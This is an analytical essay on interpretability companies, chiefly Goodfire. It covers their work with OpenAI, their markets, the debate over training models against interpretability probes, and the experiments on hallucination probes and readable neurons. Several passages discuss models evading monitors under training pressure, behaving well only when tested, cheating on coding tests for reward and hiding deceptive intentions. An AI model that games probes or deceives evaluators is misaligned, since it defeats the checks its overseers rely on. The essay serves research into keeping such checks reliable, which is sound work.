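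Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI is covering the computing costs, but Transluce is taking no other payment. Transluce has editorial control of its report and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. It must let OpenAI request redactions and cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). It will set its own priorities within the access it and OpenAI agree on.

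Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience and expects them to use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses, but the description Mowshowitz quotes includes no equivalent of Apollo Research's two planned reports. He thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, and was glad that OpenAI was getting extra help with interpretability. The description does not mention a fee, so it is unclear whether Goodfire is earning revenue from the work.

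Contract work of this kind may be exactly what safety needs. It lets interpretability researchers work with the people who can change a frontier model while it is still in training, a route McGrath could not identify a few months earlier. It is weaker as an outside check, because a supplier hoping for more work has a reason not to embarrass its client, and the public will learn less from findings written mainly for OpenAI's staff.

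### Other sellers

Goodfire is by far the best funded of the interpretability companies Contrary Research compared in 2025. The table lists three of the smaller ones alongside Transluce.

| Organisation | Legal form | What it offers | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilde | Venture-backed company | Tools for understanding and controlling models | Raised $8 million; by 2025 had turned to infrastructure that spreads the cost of training interpretability models |
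| Reticular AI | Company | Interpretability for models of protein structure | By 2025 had built visualisation tools and demonstrated steering of structural properties |
| Wisent AI | Venture-backed company | Guardrails that read and alter a model's activations | Raised between £250,000 and £500,000 by August 2025 |
| Transluce | Non-profit | Evaluations and open tools, including one for analysing AI agents' behaviour | Beginning its OpenAI pilot in December 2026 |

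Contrary Research gives no revenue for the three companies, but their choices of market are informative. Reticular, like Goodfire, found a use for interpretability in biology. Tilde moved towards the other group of customers in Ho's post, people who do interpretability research themselves. Wisent's filters need only small sets of contrasting examples and can be working within minutes, so the company competes on speed and convenience rather than depth.

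At about the time of Ho's post, an engineer spent three months trying to start a business selling interpretability as a service and had trouble finding even a first customer. Investors told him the ideas were not far enough along. Some potential users regarded interpretability as nice to have, because they could run a language model again when it gave them a bad answer. This would explain some of the appeal of scientific customers. A laboratory that wants to buy an explanation of what its model has discovered about DNA gains nothing from running the model again.

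### Ho's forecasts of spending and regulation

Ho forecasts that a mid to high single-digit percentage of AI spending will go to risk and compliance, or roughly $5 billion to $9 billion of every $100 billion. If 1% of that went to interpretability, all its sellers would share $50 million to $90 million.

Spending is hard to check against the forecast because companies seldom report AI risk spending separately. Contrary Research puts the market for "explainable AI" at about $10 billion in 2025 and $25 billion in 2030, or growth of about 20% a year. But that label covers many products that have little in common with Goodfire's, including software that explains simple statistical models.

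The low cost of probes also makes it hard to earn much from selling them. Goodfire reported that its monitors cost $185 per million exchanges, so a company handling a billion exchanges a year could run them for about $185,000. Even if nearly every AI company adopted this kind of monitoring, the market for it could still be small.

Regulation, the other possible source of demand in Ho's post, has so far done little to change this. No law in force appears to require companies to examine a model's internals. The EU's AI Act, which Contrary Research cites as a source of demand, entered into force in August 2024 and includes transparency duties for high-risk systems. A company can meet these largely with documentation and instructions that help customers interpret the system's output.

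Political pressure may have done more. OpenAI said its embedded assessments fulfilled commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, and Mowshowitz considered this plausible. Only one of the four assignments, Goodfire's, is mainly about interpretability.

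## Whether the research helps alignment, and the dispute over training on interpretability

Goodfire's intentional design research programme uses interpretability tools to control what a model learns during training. If it works, developers could prevent a model from acquiring dangerous habits. Critics fear that it will make these tools unreliable, and developers need them to check whether a finished model is safe.

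### Choosing what a model learns

Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the data or the rewards, and train again. In Goodfire's early 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Tom McGrath proposed looking at what the model is about to learn from each training example and intervening before it does.

His example is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic, but it also makes the model talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire starts from the gradient, which measures how much the training error would change if each activation rose slightly. Each feature i then gets a score:

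aᵢ = average over all tokens of fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

As before, dᵢ is the feature's direction and fᵢ is how active it is. The gradient at that token is g. Suppose that the pirate direction is (1, 0), the arithmetic direction is (0, 1), and the text has only two tokens (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Gradient g | Pirate feature | Arithmetic feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arr" | (−2, 0) | 3 × (−2) = −6 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
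| "twelve" | (−1, −2) | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 4 × (−2) = −8 |
| Average | | −3.5 | −4 |

Both scores are negative, so strengthening either feature would reduce the error. An ordinary training step would therefore tend to strengthen both. In McGrath's real example, the list also included features for encouraging language and for sentences beginning with "So", which have nothing to do with arithmetic.

With such a list, an engineer could keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate speech. McGrath also imagines a language model doing this for every example, following written principles. But deleting the pirate part of each update doesn't work, because training on the text still rewards pirate speech and the model eventually learns it. McGrath writes that better algorithms exist, though so far they mostly shape fairly simple behaviours, and he calls the scoring method itself "somewhat hacky".

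An engineer could solve the pirate problem without intentional design by generating the same arithmetic in plain English. Intentional design would matter more for lessons that nobody thought to look for. The closest published test is the study of preference data by Bhalla and colleagues, who predicted such lessons much better than they prevented them.

McGrath also expects the method to let models learn more from less data and to give a "dramatically better return to scale". That efficiency would make the method easier to sell, but Ho worried that it could harm safety, since anyone could use it to build a more capable model. McGrath has committed Goodfire to not working on self-improving superintelligence. A critic on LessWrong replied that the leading AI companies openly pursue that goal, so the commitment would mean little if Goodfire sold them the method.

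### The objection

Some people in the field call training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". Their argument against a company that sells it goes roughly like this:

1. Training a model to do well on a measurement makes the measurement less reliable.
2. Developers will need interpretability as an independent check on finished models.
3. Goodfire's business is to train models on interpretability measurements.
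4. The more it succeeds, the less developers will be able to trust the check.

The first premise is true of many measurements. If a dishonesty probe raises fewer alarms after training, the model may have become more honest or the probe may no longer detect its dishonesty, and training rewards both outcomes equally.

The second premise matters because a model might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Interpretability tools could reveal this, provided that training has not shaped what they measure. Dario Amodei has proposed reserving interpretability for testing models and keeping it out of training.

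People disagree most about the third premise. McGrath confirmed on LessWrong that training on interpretability is one of several directions at Goodfire and that the company's profits don't depend on it. The critic thought the technique was central to Goodfire's sales pitch, after reading its marketing and speaking to people who knew the company well. The scientific projects support McGrath's account, since their purpose was to learn from models rather than to retrain them.

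The critic also defended the slow cycle of training and testing that McGrath wants to replace. That cycle is currently one of the main reasons to believe that nobody is optimising a model's internals to look good. But it still allows some optimisation pressure. If developers check a probe after every training run and keep changing the recipe until the probe stops flagging problems, they are also selecting for models that satisfy the probe, though far more weakly than if the probe scored every answer. Even the monitoring that Goodfire is doing for OpenAI could have this effect. The important question is therefore how much pressure a measurement can take before it fails. The critic agreed that this was worth studying, but doubted that Goodfire was the right organisation to do it.

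### McGrath's replies

McGrath accepts that the simplest version of the technique fails. If a probe reads the activations of the model being trained, training can change those activations without changing what the model does. Goodfire therefore runs the probe on a frozen copy, an earlier version of the model that training doesn't alter. The frozen copy processes each answer written by the model being trained, and the probe reads the copy's activations. The model being trained can improve its score only by writing different text.

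That text could still mislead the probe, but the frozen copy blocks the most direct way of making the probe unreliable. McGrath reports that this setup kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

McGrath suggests using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing, so that the tests remain an independent check. Tools used in training must use little compute because they run constantly. A developer tests a finished model much less often, so it can use slower methods, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model. McGrath concedes that the tools may not be different enough. The most successful ones so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts. If training pushes a behaviour into a form that doesn't fit that assumption, all of them could miss it.

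Goodfire is developing a wider range of tools, but researchers may not be able to use one to check another's results. Dan Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that he expects different tools to suit different parts of the network. He thinks one will suit the main stream of activations that runs through the network and another will suit attention, which moves information between tokens, while neurons may be readable with little extra help. Such tools would complement one another, but an independent check needs at least two that cover the same part.

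Other critics doubted that choosing among features avoids the problem. One LessWrong commenter argued that choosing features would help only if developers could identify and correctly interpret every component, because otherwise the pressure moves to the parts they don't understand. There are always such parts at present, because a sparse autoencoder reproduces activations only approximately and whatever it leaves out has no label. McGrath also notes that features can change meaning during training, which would make old labels wrong, and lists this as an unsolved problem.

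This is a good reason not to trust a model just because its labelled features look harmless, but a weaker reason to think it will be worse than a model trained in the ordinary way, since ordinary training filters out nothing. The main danger is that developers will be overconfident.

Another commenter thought that some ways of connecting a system's internals to its rewards could be very helpful, and gave human compassion as an example. People feel compassion just because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must respond to beliefs, yet compassion doesn't wear off with age. The commenter wanted a theory of which connections are robust, and expected it to look quite different from Goodfire's work.

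In another LessWrong discussion, McGrath wrote that he would endorse the technique for something as risky as training a frontier model only if someone found a strong way to keep training and testing separate. He therefore accepts much of the critics' case for now, but one executive's forum comment doesn't bind Goodfire's customers or a future owner.

### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's main evidence for the frozen copy comes from Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter open model from Google, to make fewer false statements in long factual answers. The questions came from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history.

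A larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first searched the web and labelled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. The researchers used the labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations, one to find factual claims and another to estimate whether each was false. When the second probe raised an alarm, Gemma had to decide whether to keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it. Two more probes, running on the frozen copy, judged the withdrawals and corrections. The reward was a product:

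reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma graded legibility and relevance, so an unreadable or irrelevant answer would earn little even if the probe liked it.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. It generated 32 possible responses to each alarm and used the probes to choose one. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

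| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in its first attempt | 10 |
| Seeing corrections earlier in an answer makes the model more accurate in the rest of it | 35 |
| Withdrawals and corrections remove false claims directly | 13 |

Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the monitor while the model answers. Without it, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original. The untrained model hallucinated about 31% less when the same monitor was running and corrections were inserted into its answers. Training clearly helped, but the 58% reduction came from using the trained model and the monitor together.

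Choosing the best of 256 responses with the probes also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing with Gemma's own grades. Gemma's activations evidently contained information that Gemma could not use when asked for a grade. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Using Gemini with web search instead would have cost an estimated $344,064, about 90 times as much.

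The method had few obvious side effects. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become more cautious. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But inserting repeated or severe corrections occasionally made an answer break down.

The most important result for the dispute is that the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They selected successful withdrawals and corrections about as often when run on the trained model's activations as on the original's, although the researchers tested this in only one training run. The monitoring probes, which were not part of the reward, also remained useful. With corrections inserted, they detected 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 85% of their alarms were correct.

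Gemini supplied the labels for training the probes and also graded the final answers, so a systematic error in its judgement could affect both. The researchers audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk. They warn that the probes might fail under longer training. They conclude that, in this experiment, it was easier for the model to learn the desired behaviour than to get around the probe.

### From hallucination to deception

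The experiment disproves the strongest form of the first premise, that any training on a probe ruins it. It doesn't show how much such training a probe can withstand, or whether the same setup would work for deception.

The researchers could check for hallucinations without the probe by having Gemini look up each claim on the web, so they would have noticed if the probe's scores had improved while the answers had not. A developer worried that a model is hiding its intentions may have no such independent check, and would be relying on interpretability because the model's words and behaviour were not enough evidence.

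The incentives were also favourable, because Gemma received no reward for inventing facts. A model that cheats on a coding test can gain reward by cheating, so a probe's penalty has to compete with that reward, and the pressure to get around the probe may be much stronger.

In a more relevant experiment, one team would plant a hidden deceptive behaviour in a model and train against it with one set of tools, and another team would look for it with different tools. The first team would already know the right answer, so a web search wouldn't be needed to supply it. McGrath wrote that all the proposed solutions to the testing problem were still hypothetical and needed extensive testing before being used in frontier training.

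### Readable neurons

Goodfire's other research could help safety even if intentional design never does. The company has openly released some of its sparse autoencoders, so outside groups can study models without paying to train their own. It is harder to show that this has made anyone safer. Apollo Research was an early partner for Ember, but there is no prominent case of an outside group using Goodfire's tools to find a dangerous fault it would otherwise have missed.

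In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the company's boldest scientific claim, that researchers can read most neurons directly, without first training an autoencoder to separate their meanings. If so, anyone with a model's parameters could study its basic parts much more cheaply. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reported praise for the paper from Sam Altman and from an OpenAI researcher who called it a "major moment in scientific history".

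Cammarata started with InceptionV1, the old image model from the car and cat neuron example. Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. He retrained it with design changes that engineers now use routinely, keeping the size and training data the same, and judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated ones.

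He thinks most of the apparent muddle in language models comes from neurons that start with one idea and expand to related ones. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations as separate cases, and estimated that about 90% of cases had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. He cautions that the new figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one regards as a single thing, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

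More systematic evidence followed in November from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and found that:

- Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons in its specialised sub-networks increased its average prediction error by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest.
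- A language model given only a neuron's description could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off.

The last test is the most convincing, because a vague description would not have restored much of what the neuron does. The 95% is easier to achieve than it sounds, because most random passages are obviously unrelated to what a neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado, a harder test would be telling Colorado from Utah. A small average error can also hide a large effect on rare behaviour, which is often what safety researchers care about.

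testingthewaters asked which texts the results were based on and proposed trying the methods on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn within a single prompt. The explanations should also predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. Those tests would bear more directly on alignment, since a dangerous model may behave normally on familiar text.

Chris Potts and Jacob Hilton mostly doubt how much follows from reading neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Potts said that the essay doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, and Hilton thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. This could be consistent with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could know what activates each neuron and still not know how thousands of them combine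 to produce a decision. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Nanda's assessment fits the evidence best so far. Readable neurons would give safety researchers a better starting point and perhaps another tool for testing, but Goodfire has not yet used them to explain a case of deception in a frontier model.

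### What commercial funding added

Much of this research might have happened without Goodfire. Anthropic and others developed sparse autoencoders before the company existed, Cammarata began studying neurons at OpenAI, and McGrath had led interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Tigges and colleagues also describe their work as part of a growing literature on neurons. Commercial money helped fund much of the earlier work too, but it came from the budgets of large AI companies rather than from selling interpretability.

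Not every experiment needed venture capital. A well-funded charity could probably have paid for the hallucination experiment, whose probe rewards cost less than $4,000 to compute, excluding salaries, data collection and the rest of the training. Investors' money probably mattered more for hiring a large team and letting it work on the same problems for years, and for the larger models Balsam had in mind when he called computing power a bottleneck.

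Commercial funding may have made the most difference to intentional design, the research that critics most fear will do harm, because it seems the least likely to have received the same support elsewhere. Many safety researchers regarded training on interpretability as taboo, which would have discouraged donors who relied on their advice, while investors could see the appeal of a better way to train models.
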